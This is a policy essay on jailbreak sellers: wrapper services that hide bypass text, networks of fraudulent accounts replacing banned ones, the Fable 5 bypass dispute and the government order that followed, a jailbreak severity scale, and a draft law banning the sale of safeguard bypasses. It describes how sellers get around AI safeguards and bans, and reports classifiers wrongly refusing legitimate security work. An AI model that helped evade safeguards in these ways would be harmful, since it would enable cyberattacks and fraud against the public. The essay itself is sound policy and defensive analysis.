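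Cutting off the underlying model could be much more effective. When police closed Webstresser, several smaller booters seem to have failed too because they had been reselling its attacks. An AI developer could similarly disable many wrapper services at once. But closing accounts one at a time would achieve little if replacements are cheap. If the developer closed the seller's account every day, new keys at the $4 that Trim reported paying would cost the seller about $1,460 a year, or 6% of the profit. The developer would have to recognise the bypass itself and block it on new accounts before customers could use them much. Some sellers would then switch to open-weight models, and would have to persuade customers to pay for a product they could download for free.

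Legal action against a named person is the hardest to recover from, because an operator can replace a website or a key but can't erase a criminal record. Arrests did not reliably deter other sellers, though. Collier and colleagues found that news of court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks.

The deterrent effect of a fine depends heavily on the chance of getting caught. If the seller in this example faced a 5% chance each year of a $50,000 fine, the expected cost would be $2,500, about a tenth of the $24,000 annual profit. At the same odds, cancelling the profit would take a fine of $480,000, which the seller could never pay. A $50,000 fine would cancel it only if the yearly chance were 48%. Investigators would therefore gain more against small sellers by identifying them quickly than by asking for higher penalties.

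## What AI developers can do against sellers

When police seize a jailbreak seller's website, the bypass still works. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can disable the bypass overnight for every customer, including those of a wrapper service, once it knows what to change. Working that out can take weeks, as it did with Fable 5. Truck makers, by contrast, usually can't make owners update trucks already sold.

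### Classifiers and their false alarms

Anthropic has published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block, including requests that help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. The list also includes penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, because Anthropic can't yet tell the professionals from the criminals. The classifiers should allow ordinary debugging and patching.

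These classifiers do not cover fraud that involves no malware or hacking. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some other kinds of misuse. Scams are a large part of what jailbreak sellers advertise, so a model with excellent defences against hacking could still be useful to many of the sellers' customers.

False alarms are hard to avoid because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 harmful ones and 9,999 innocent ones. Fable 5's classifiers have annoyed many of the people they are supposed to help. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that security workers joked on launch day that the model refused basic defensive tasks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*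 (2026) reports that when its writer used Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks, a classifier passed the question to an older model.

Blocking legitimate work may also send customers to jailbreak sellers. Diesel owners remove their filters partly because the filters cause trouble, and a security tester whose work keeps getting blocked has a similar motive to buy a bypass. A stricter classifier could therefore stop more attacks and also increase demand for jailbreaks, though nobody seems to have measured the effect on demand.

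Better classifiers won't end the trade in jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. But whether a bypass is profitable to sell depends on how much work it takes to find, which the proof does not address. A seller can make a living from a bypass that takes an afternoon to find and works for two months, but probably not from one that takes a team of experts weeks to find and stops working within days.

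### Keeping records and closing accounts

Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) admits that this has "real costs" with customers but says the company needs the data to study jailbreaks. Once Anthropic has identified a bypass, it can search the stored requests for other accounts that used it. A wrapper service should stand out because the same hidden text accompanies thousands of unrelated questions. The privacy drawback is that everyone's conversations sit on the company's servers for a month, where a thief might steal them or a court might order the company to hand them over.

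Developers can then close the accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million banned in the previous six months. It is hard to tell from these totals how many bans involved jailbreaks, because they cover every kind of violation, including using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. AI Productivity reports that Anthropic banned only 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

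Resellers plan for bans. Anthropic describes commercial services that resell access to Claude through "hydra clusters", large networks of fraudulent accounts. According to The Hacker News (2026), one of these networks ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each account that Anthropic closed. Replacing 20,000 accounts at $4 each, the price Trim reported paying for a Claude key, would cost $80,000, which might ruin a small reseller. But accounts can cost even less. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that the security company Okta found a reseller that relied on free trial credits, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud service gives new customers. Cloud companies could hurt this business by withholding the credits until they verify the customer's identity.

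Developers' own accounts of their successes are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic banned the accounts in every case, and only one case involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. In that case, someone was using the model's answers to train another model. Finding only one such case may mean that the stronger safeguards work. But Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of those months, and the report can include only misuse that Anthropic noticed.

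### Identity checks

A ban works better if the developer knows the customer's identity, because a new account is much easier to get than a new passport. Developers already check identities for some of their riskiest features. For example, Boston Global Forum's *Anthropic and OpenAI Signal an AIWS Need for Trust Infrastructure in Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how OpenAI began testing a programme called Trusted Access with a model it considered highly capable at hacking. CNAS lists identity checks among the measures a government could ask for after a serious jailbreak, and they are milder than closing public access.

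Checks also reduce false alarms, because the developer can relax its classifiers for vetted testers. This gives criminals a reason to buy vetted accounts, which forum sellers already offer for hundreds of dollars. But the developer can trace such an account to a named person, who loses the account and perhaps their career if they sold it.

AI developers would do better to limit identity checks to customers who want help with penetration testing or who send requests on behalf of thousands of other people, as a wrapper service does. Checking everyone would be excessive, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, often for questions about their health or marriage that they would not want linked to their passport.

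### Buying from sellers and paying researchers

Academics and security companies have bought jailbreak products to study them, but developers don't seem to have published any account of doing the same. It would be cheap, since a year's subscription to templates like those of BRUTUS costs $2,400 even at the top price of $200 a month. In the case Group-IB described, defenders took about two months to add a template to public detection rules, while a developer with a subscription would have had it on the first day.

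If a seller runs a wrapper service, the developer could buy access, send a harmless but unusual sentence through the seller's chatbot, and then search its own records for that sentence. A match would reveal the seller's account and the text of the bypass. Outside researchers can't do this because they don't have the records. Developers would sometimes pay for a fake. They would also be giving money to criminals, so they should keep the purchases small and tell the police.

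Developers can also pay researchers to report bypasses before anyone sells them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay for bypasses that unlock help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement with no end date. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related bypasses of Fable 5 is open to anyone and lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing, but it pays nothing. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon,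 and got only an automated reply.

Both writers work for organisations that do AI safety research, so they would benefit from better programmes, but their complaint is specific and easy to check. Anthropic has warned that without well-paid ways to report a jailbreak, a malicious researcher may sell it instead. The small seller imagined in the previous section made $24,000 a year from 40 subscribers, and a large AI company could easily offer more for a serious bypass. Rewards won't stop every sale, because a dishonest seller could sell the bypass for a month and then claim the reward. Developers could discourage this by refusing to pay for anything already on sale, which is another reason to watch the market.

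### Sharing what they find

If one developer closes a wrapper service's account, the operator can move to a competitor's model. Kriminal.ai's code already named Grok and Claude. Developers therefore need to tell each other about sellers as well as bypasses. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

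They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them and warn every affected developer at once. Software companies have had a similar body since 1988, CERT/CC, which coordinates the repair of security flaws. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC. However, a researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement with one company may not be free to warn a second that the same bypass works on its model.

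### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, but only to selected organisations. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times, and the government did not object. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got past some of Fable 5's safeguards while testing it. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon reported the results to Anthropic.

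According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government learned of the bypass almost by accident. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models were a concern. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

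The two sides disagree about what happened next. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, without explaining the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company. Fortune (2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

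At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to have a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including those on its own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick wrote in his letter that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The department relied on a 2018 law on emerging technologies, and an export control expert said it had never used that power before. Other experts doubted the law applied, because customers use these models remotely and nobody exports them. A source familiar with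 the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the bypass or pausing access.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that recalling a model over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's findings, denied in a post that they amounted to a jailbreak (quoted in Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*).

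Anthropic has the stronger argument about this bypass. In its later tests, every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company ran those tests itself and chose to show Moussouris the report, but the government has not published anything that contradicts them. The government's concern makes more sense if it is about the next bypass. If researchers got past one safeguard within days, a hostile intelligence service might find a more serious way through and tell nobody. CNAS notes that, by Anthropic's own account, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

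The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon earlier in the year over military uses of its models. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, partly because Anthropic had given a growing number of organisations access to Mythos.

In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He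 kept the right to reimpose the order.

Anthropic has committed to giving the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, telling officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and helping write a voluntary industry standard. The new classifier blocks more innocent requests during routine coding.

### How much should the maker have to prevent?

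No jailbreak seller was involved. The state acted against the maker because researchers had found and reported a bypass. Emissions law also puts duties on makers, but milder ones. California's onboard diagnostics regulation requires carmakers to design engine computers so that people can't change the settings without specialised tools and procedures. It allows exemptions for models unlikely to need this protection, based partly on whether performance chips for them are already on sale.

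The carmaker has to make tampering difficult, not impossible. Dozens of firms wrote delete tunes anyway, and EPA went after those firms without ordering Ford to stop selling pickups. Anthropic faced a stricter demand. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

A good argument for asking more of an AI developer than of a carmaker is that the developer can fix its product after release. Developers could sensibly be required to resist known techniques, accept reports from outsiders and repair serious weaknesses by a deadline. If a report can instead lead to a shutdown within a day, developers have less reason to invite reports and researchers may hesitate to send them. Ma quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who warned that AI companies might become less willing to discuss weaknesses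 with the government. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers may already ignore some reports because they fear a written record would help someone sue them for negligence.

### Scoring a jailbreak

A deadline for repairs should depend on how dangerous the bypass is. Anthropic is drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The version it published in July 2026, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. It adds up scores for four things:

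- capability gain: how far the bypass takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for
- ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the bypass into an attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise that level, for instance if the developer cannot fix the problem quickly, but they cannot lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while one that produces a textbook example of a common website attack is CJS-0.

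One hypothetical seller charges $20 on Telegram for a prompt that gets a chatbot to find an old flaw that any free scanner can detect. Another charges $500 a month for a wrapper service with a hidden bypass that lets customers find unknown flaws in many kinds of software and write working attacks.

| | $20 prompt | $500 wrapper service |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, since free tools do the same | Highest score |
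| Breadth | Not scored | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | High, because the service does the work |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Unclear |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

The wrapper service reveals a gap in how the draft scores discoverability. Only the operator knows the bypass, which suggests a low score, but anyone with $500 can use it. For a bypass on sale, assessors should consider how easily people can buy access to it, even if they never see its text.

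Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find the flaw before then would have scored highly, but the same bypass would score zero today because every scanner can find it. So if a case against a seller takes three years to reach court, the judge should use the score at the time of the sale.

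Anthropic has an interest in how this scale works. The bypass that cost it 18 days of sales would probably rate CJS-0, because scoring ends when there is zero capability gain. The rule is still reasonable, but someone other than the developer should apply it. Resilient Cyber suggests moving the scale to an independent standards group such as OWASP, which is developing its own scoring system for AI weaknesses. Anthropic called its scale an early draft, and no later version appears to have come out.

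CNAS would have the government rate a bypass on how dangerous the unlocked material is, how widely the bypass has spread, how many subjects it works for, and whether it keeps working through long conversations and tasks. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives 40% of its score to the share of tested companies and models that a bypass affects. Adding this measure to Anthropic's scale would be useful, because sellers whose bypass works on several companies' models can keep selling it even if one of those companies bans them.

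### Which sellers matter

Police and regulators could use a severity score to avoid spending months on a seller of worthless prompts, but they would also need to know how many people use the product. In software security, Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by severity score alone was no better than choosing at random, because the score doesn't measure whether anyone is exploiting them.

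Suppose one seller has 500 customers for a CJS-1 bypass and another has 40 for a CJS-3 bypass. If each level is five times as serious as the last, one CJS-3 customer counts as much as 25 CJS-1 customers, and the smaller seller matters twice as much. The factor of five is only a guess, but the example shows why investigators who only count customers or adverts can focus on the wrong seller. Developers could supply both the severity and the amount of use for wrapper services, since they can test the bypass and count the requests.

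The score covers only hacking. Investigators would need other measures for fraud or abusive images, where a bypass can do great harm without giving anyone an expert's abilities.

### When the model is already on other people's computers

Almost none of this works for open-weight models, because the developer can't monitor or repair the copies. A seller can leave out any classifier that came with the model. If a researcher reports a weakness, the developer can fix it only in the next release, and sellers can keep using the old release.

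This also limits what a government can achieve by restricting a hosted model. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that reproduced the results of the Fable 5 bypass. Immersive Labs' *Fable 5 is back* (2026) argues that withdrawing a hosted model just shifts demand to open-weight ones. The firm sells security training and gives no figures for this, but its argument is hard to rebut for abilities that both kinds of model have.

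Developers of open-weight models have to act before release, and one option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Others can train a model to stop refusing, but if it never learned the dangerous material, they also have to teach the model that material. Leaving the material out is closer to building a truck engine that produces less soot than to fitting a filter that the owner can cut out.

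Removing cyberattack material from the training data may still leave a model much better at hacking than the one before it. Suppose a developer's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test, and its new one would score 90% with the material and 80% without it. Removing the material would cancel only a sixth of the improvement.

Hacking may be especially hard to remove, because much of it is ordinary programming. A model that can write software can often find flaws in it too, and removing enough to prevent this would leave the developer with a poor coding assistant. The method should work better for subjects that rely on specialised facts, such as how to make a particular nerve agent. Even then, a seller with the missing material and enough computing power could train the model on it. That takes more money and skill than pasting in a prompt, so fewer sellers would manage it, but those who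 did would have a product that customers couldn't easily get for free.

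## How a ban on selling AI safeguard bypasses could be written

Neither the United States nor the EU has a general ban on selling AI safeguard bypasses. The Clean Air Act's ban on defeat devices, with its principal-effect test and should-know standard, offers a decent outline for one. Most of it carries over to AI with some adjustment, but AI models have no officially approved set of safeguards comparable to a truck's approved emission controls.

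### Which safeguards to protect

The simplest ban would cover bypasses of any restriction a developer sets. Developers usually notice new dangers before legislators do, and they could restrict them without Congress ever having to update the law. But such a ban would turn each company's rules into public law, including rules against swearing. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that it knows are probably harmless, so a seller could break this law without making anybody less safe.

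A ban could instead list the harms that matter. A reasonable list would have three entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; serious cyberattacks; and sexual images of children or of adults who haven't consented. Almost nobody thinks an AI system should help with these.

A legislature could also set a very high threshold for harm. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the bill would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. That threshold may suit a law on how developers manage their most capable models, but it wouldn't suit a sales ban, because prosecutors could hardly ever show that one seller's jailbreak put 50 lives at risk.

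Fraud is the most awkward omission from the list, since sellers routinely advertise to scammers. But safeguards against fraud are often too weak for a bypass to make much difference. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) cites a study in which OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to evade them. Existing fraud laws also apply to a seller who markets to scammers.

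### The missing baseline

When the EPA approves a new truck for sale, it approves a particular configuration of hardware and software, so investigators who later test a modified truck know what to compare it with. But AI developers can change their safeguards at any time. Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 within three weeks of releasing it, so a product could defeat a safeguard that did not exist when the seller wrote the advert.

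It is hard to say exactly what a model's safeguards block, even on a given day. The U.S. Copyright Office called the line between allowed and blocked prompts ill-defined, because filters miss some harmful requests by chance and people disagree about what to block. Developers and researchers can also disagree about whether someone has defeated a safeguard. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports that a researcher claimed to have broken through the model's controls and that Anthropic denied the demonstration had bypassed its classifiers. A court would need a way to settle these disputes without relying only on the developer's word.

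Official filings might substitute for EPA's approved configuration. The advocacy group ARI counts three states that require frontier safety frameworks, documents in which developers of the most capable models explain how they manage serious risks (*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*). California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish any material change to their framework, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. In the EU, developers who follow the official code of practice send regulators a safety framework and a report on each of their riskiest models.

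These filings are too general to show what a product defeated. In a 2025 report, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers, after-the-fact monitoring and access controls among its safeguards, and warned that their effectiveness "may shift dynamically". A judge could learn from the report that Anthropic used classifiers, but not whether they would have blocked a particular request on the day the product was sold.

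Filings also leave out many developers. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require frameworks only from developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to ArcaMax. If a sales ban protected only the safeguards described in filings, it would be legal to sell a jailbreak for a start-up's model even if selling the same one for OpenAI's model were illegal. The state laws deal with catastrophic risks, so filings under them need not mention safeguards against fake nudes. The EU's filings are mostly confidential, and it would be unfair to punish a seller for defeating a safeguard described only in a secret document.

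The American filings may not survive in their present form. A Senate draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In the House, three members have outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks nationally and let states go further (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

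Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make filings more useful. It would give a Commerce Department official 180 days to set minimum contents for frameworks and define which changes count as material, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Licensed outside bodies would then judge whether each framework was adequate. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this approach to writing technical standards into the law. However, a framework still would not list what a model refuses.

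A better baseline is how the ordinary model responds to the same requests. Investigators could send 200 requests for help with a listed harm to the ordinary model, then send them through the seller's product on the same day. Suppose the ordinary model answers 6 and the product gets answers to those and 144 more. The product has then unlocked 144 of the 194 requests that the model refused, or 74%. A law could treat defeating safeguards as a principal effect of any product that unlocks at least half of the refused requests. Sellers could check their products against that threshold, whereas the EZ Lynk ruling gave makers of general-purpose tuning equipment no number to check against.

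The government already has people who could do this. Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5. The testers should keep their test requests secret so that sellers can't prepare for them, and should use harmless stand-ins for the most dangerous subjects. They also need to test promptly and keep the results, because a developer may have retired the model by the time a case reaches court.

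Comparing an altered model with the original is easiest when the model is open-weight. In this respect, open-weight models are much more like trucks than hosted chatbots are, because the original download never changes and investigators can still check the altered copy against it years later.

A ban on selling bypasses would not cover a model that never had safeguards. A firm could train or find such a model and sell access to it without defeating anything. Truck makers have no such loophole, because the law limits emissions from every new truck. To close the gap, Congress would have to require safeguards against the listed harms before it banned removing those safeguards. ARI (2026) proposes something similar for the largest developers, whose published frameworks would have to meet federal minimum standards.

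### What sellers may not do

The draft here covers only sales and other paid supply of bypasses. The best argument for also covering free distribution is that uncensored models on Hugging Face reach far more people than any paid service. But the people who publish those models include many researchers and hobbyists, and a ban on giving information away is much harder to defend as a limit on speech. The draft treats products designed to work together as one product, so that a seller can't avoid the ban by splitting them between companies.

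Lawmakers must also choose a purpose test. A main-purpose test like the one in section 1201 of copyright law protects general-purpose tools, but it would let the seller of an uncensored chatbot argue that most customers write fiction. The Clean Air Act's phrase "a principal effect" avoids this argument.

Such a ban is also fairer to sellers than it sounds, because a firm that removes all of a model's safeguards, even if only because that is easier, has chosen to sell the dangerous bypasses too. It could instead remove the restrictions on violent fiction and keep the refusals on nerve agents and malware, much as a tuner can add horsepower and leave the soot filter working.

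The knowledge standard could range from proof of intent to strict liability, where the seller's state of mind doesn't matter. Requiring intent protects honest sellers best, but a careful criminal can make intent hard to prove by putting "ethical use only" on the website and never asking what customers are doing. Strict liability would remove that problem, but it would also catch a web host that had no idea what a customer was running. A should-know standard is a sensible middle course for software and services, because their operators can see how people use them.

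For text sold on its own, the government should have to prove that the seller intended buyers to cause a listed harm. A writer can't see what readers do, and courts are much more likely to accept a limit on speech that intentionally helps with a crime.

### Penalties, enforcers and sellers abroad

The Clean Air Act counts each defeat device as a violation, which makes little sense for bypasses sold by subscription. For four imaginary sellers, the table compares the Act's current maximum penalty of $5,911 per sale with a penalty of three times the seller's revenue. The table counts each monthly payment as a sale.

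| Seller | Payments in a year | Revenue | At $5,911 per payment | Three times revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous prompt shop | 300 at $20 | $6,000 | $1.8 million | $18,000 |
| Wrapper service | 6,000 at $50 | $300,000 | $35.5 million | $900,000 |
| Firm selling altered models | 12,000 at $20 | $240,000 | $70.9 million | $720,000 |
| Researcher's newsletter | 24,000 at $10 | $240,000 | $141.9 million | $720,000 |

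A fine for each payment would expose the researcher to the largest penalty and the prompt shop to the smallest, regardless of how dangerous they are. The argument for it is that investigators need only count sales. A fine based on revenue would be better, because it would take away the profit and produce a total that some sellers could pay. It would need a minimum, perhaps $50,000, since someone might sell a very dangerous bypass cheaply. A severity score could help a judge set the final amount.

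The draft leaves enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to state attorneys general, rather than AI developers. Developers would be the most eager enforcers. They hold the evidence, and Microsoft has already shown that it will spend money on such a case. But a developer could also use the law to threaten a critic or competitor, and even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend. Having both federal and state enforcers would make a change of president less likely to stop enforcement, as long as Congress didn't override the states. If Congress wants criminal penalties for the worst sellers, it should write them into the law so that prosecutors don't again have to look for an older law that might apply.

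Sellers abroad are the hardest to deal with. The ban can apply to anyone who sells to customers in the United States, but a seller in another country still has to be brought to court. Extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so it would rarely work until other countries passed similar laws. Seizing the seller's website is faster than extradition, but the seller can often reopen just as fast.

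The most promising tool is a court order that requires an AI developer, web host or payment company to stop serving a named seller. Congress would have to write an exception to Section 230 to allow such orders against some of these companies. An order could cut off a foreign wrapper service from the American model it uses, but it would do nothing about an open-weight model running on a foreign server.

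### The draft in plain words

1. Nobody may sell a service, program or altered model if a principal effect is to unlock help with a listed harm that the original model's safeguards refuse, and the seller knows or should know that customers use it for such help.
2. The listed harms are mass-casualty weapons, serious cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or non-consenting adults.
3. Text sold on its own breaks the rule only if the seller intends buyers to use it to cause a listed harm.
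4. Using, buying or possessing a bypass, or publishing one for free, does not break this rule.
5. A seller who supplies good-faith testers, and has the documents to prove it, is exempt.
6. The civil penalty is up to three times the seller's revenue from the product or $50,000, whichever is higher.

### Who counts as a researcher

The fifth rule needs the most explanation, because people who test safeguards do much the same thing as people who defeat them for profit. American law already has a usable definition of good-faith research, in a 2022 policy that told federal prosecutors not to charge people for such research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines good-faith research as testing, investigating or fixing a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make that kind of product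 or its users safer.

The policy also rules out federal charges based only on breaking a website's terms of service. Calling something research is no "free pass" under the policy, which gives the example of someone who finds flaws in order to extort money from the owner.

This policy gives researchers only limited protection. A future administration could withdraw it, and it does not stop a company from suing, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy To Provide Clarity For Cybersecurity Research* points out. It also may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for discrimination or fake intimate images, because those are not obviously security flaws.

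In the U.S. Copyright Office's 2024 review of section 1201, AI researchers asked for an exemption that would give them clearer protection when testing whether AI systems are trustworthy. The Office recommended against it, mainly because it thought they didn't need one. It found that section 1201 probably didn't cover any of three things researchers do: opening new accounts after a ban, working around limits on the number of requests, and getting past a model's safeguards.

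The Copyright Office said a chatbot's safeguards don't control access to a copyrighted work the way a password does, because a nearly infinite variety of prompts will get through without any special key. It also saw no sign that the system processes a jailbreak prompt differently from any other prompt. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, disagreed about one case. It thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would violate section 1201.

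The Office was also unconvinced that section 1201 was deterring researchers. In two cases, the obstacle was the company rather than copyright law. One team had left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main study because repeated attempts got the team's accounts suspended. An author who tested the image generator Midjourney lost his account and opened two more to finish the project. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group that supported the request, had argued that the large number of signatures on a letter about the problem showed that legal uncertainty was likely to deter research.

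The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes the Office's reasoning but notes that researchers still have no formal exemption and other techniques may be illegal. The Office was not judging the research itself. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Office, said legislators or another agency might be better suited to address the question, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

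Jailbreak sellers can use the same reasoning to argue that a prompt doesn't circumvent anything under section 1201. If they're right, AI developers lose much of their best argument under existing law. A new sales ban would create a legal risk for researchers where the Copyright Office found little in 2024, so Congress should exempt them.

A safe harbour is a promise to protect people who follow agreed rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies for a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. The paper reported that some researchers chose milder problems to study because they feared the consequences, and that researchers with friends at a company seemed to get better access. To limit this favouritism, it suggested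 letting trusted universities or non-profits decide who qualifies.

HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other firms, began offering standard terms for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt the terms agree not to sue good-faith researchers, to relax some of their terms of service for them, and to support them if somebody else makes a claim against them (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* says that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and can't withdraw the protection afterwards.

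These are good terms for a law to copy, but they are voluntary and cover only systems that the company owns or controls, so they wouldn't protect somebody who tests a competitor's model. Bounty programmes are useful but narrower still, because the company chooses the target. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, for example, invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in classifiers that the company had not yet released. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that Congress create a safe harbour for research on generative AI, which would not depend on each company's goodwill.

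EPA's reasonable-basis policy protects people who can show that a modification doesn't increase emissions. A research exemption can't work in quite this way, because a tool for testing AI safeguards is supposed to defeat them. The seller has to provide evidence about its customers instead.

EPA's insistence on documents that exist by the time of sale is worth copying because it stops a seller from inventing an excuse after investigators call. A seller of testing tools could keep a record of who each buyer is, what they are testing, and how they will store and report dangerous results. A university or professional body could vouch for buyers, as SEMA now vouches for car parts. The exemption should not require the developer's permission, because developers could refuse permission to their critics.

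A "research only" label should not count in a seller's favor by itself, because anyone can add one, just as sellers of delete tunes added "off-road use only". A seller who checks buyers and turns some away can offer those checks as evidence, with or without the label. If the seller checks nobody, the label may even count against them, because it suggests they knew what other people might do with the product.

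### Testing the draft on four sellers

**The prompt shop** sells jailbreak prompts over Telegram under a false name. If it advertises working ransomware, an enforcer could probably prove intent, and the shop would owe the minimum penalty of $50,000. But the enforcer would first have to find the owner of a business that earns $6,000 a year. If the shop advertises only "no limits", the draft doesn't cover it. This gap is tolerable because the developer can do more than an enforcer by fixing the weakness the prompts exploit.

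The draft is meant to cover the wrapper service. The operator sells a service, the comparison test would show what it unlocks, and the operator can read customers' requests for malware. The developer's records would show how many requests the service sent. An operator in the United States could face a $900,000 penalty and an order to stop. If the operator is in a country that won't cooperate, the enforcer can still get the order against the developer and the payment company.

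**The registered firm** is an imaginary company that sells altered open-weight models to security testers but accepts anyone with a credit card. It resembles Abliteration.ai, which Mills reports was incorporated in March 2026 and offers a stripped version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The imaginary firm would be breaking the law because its altered model answers what the original refuses and it should know that some of its 1,000 customers aren't testers.

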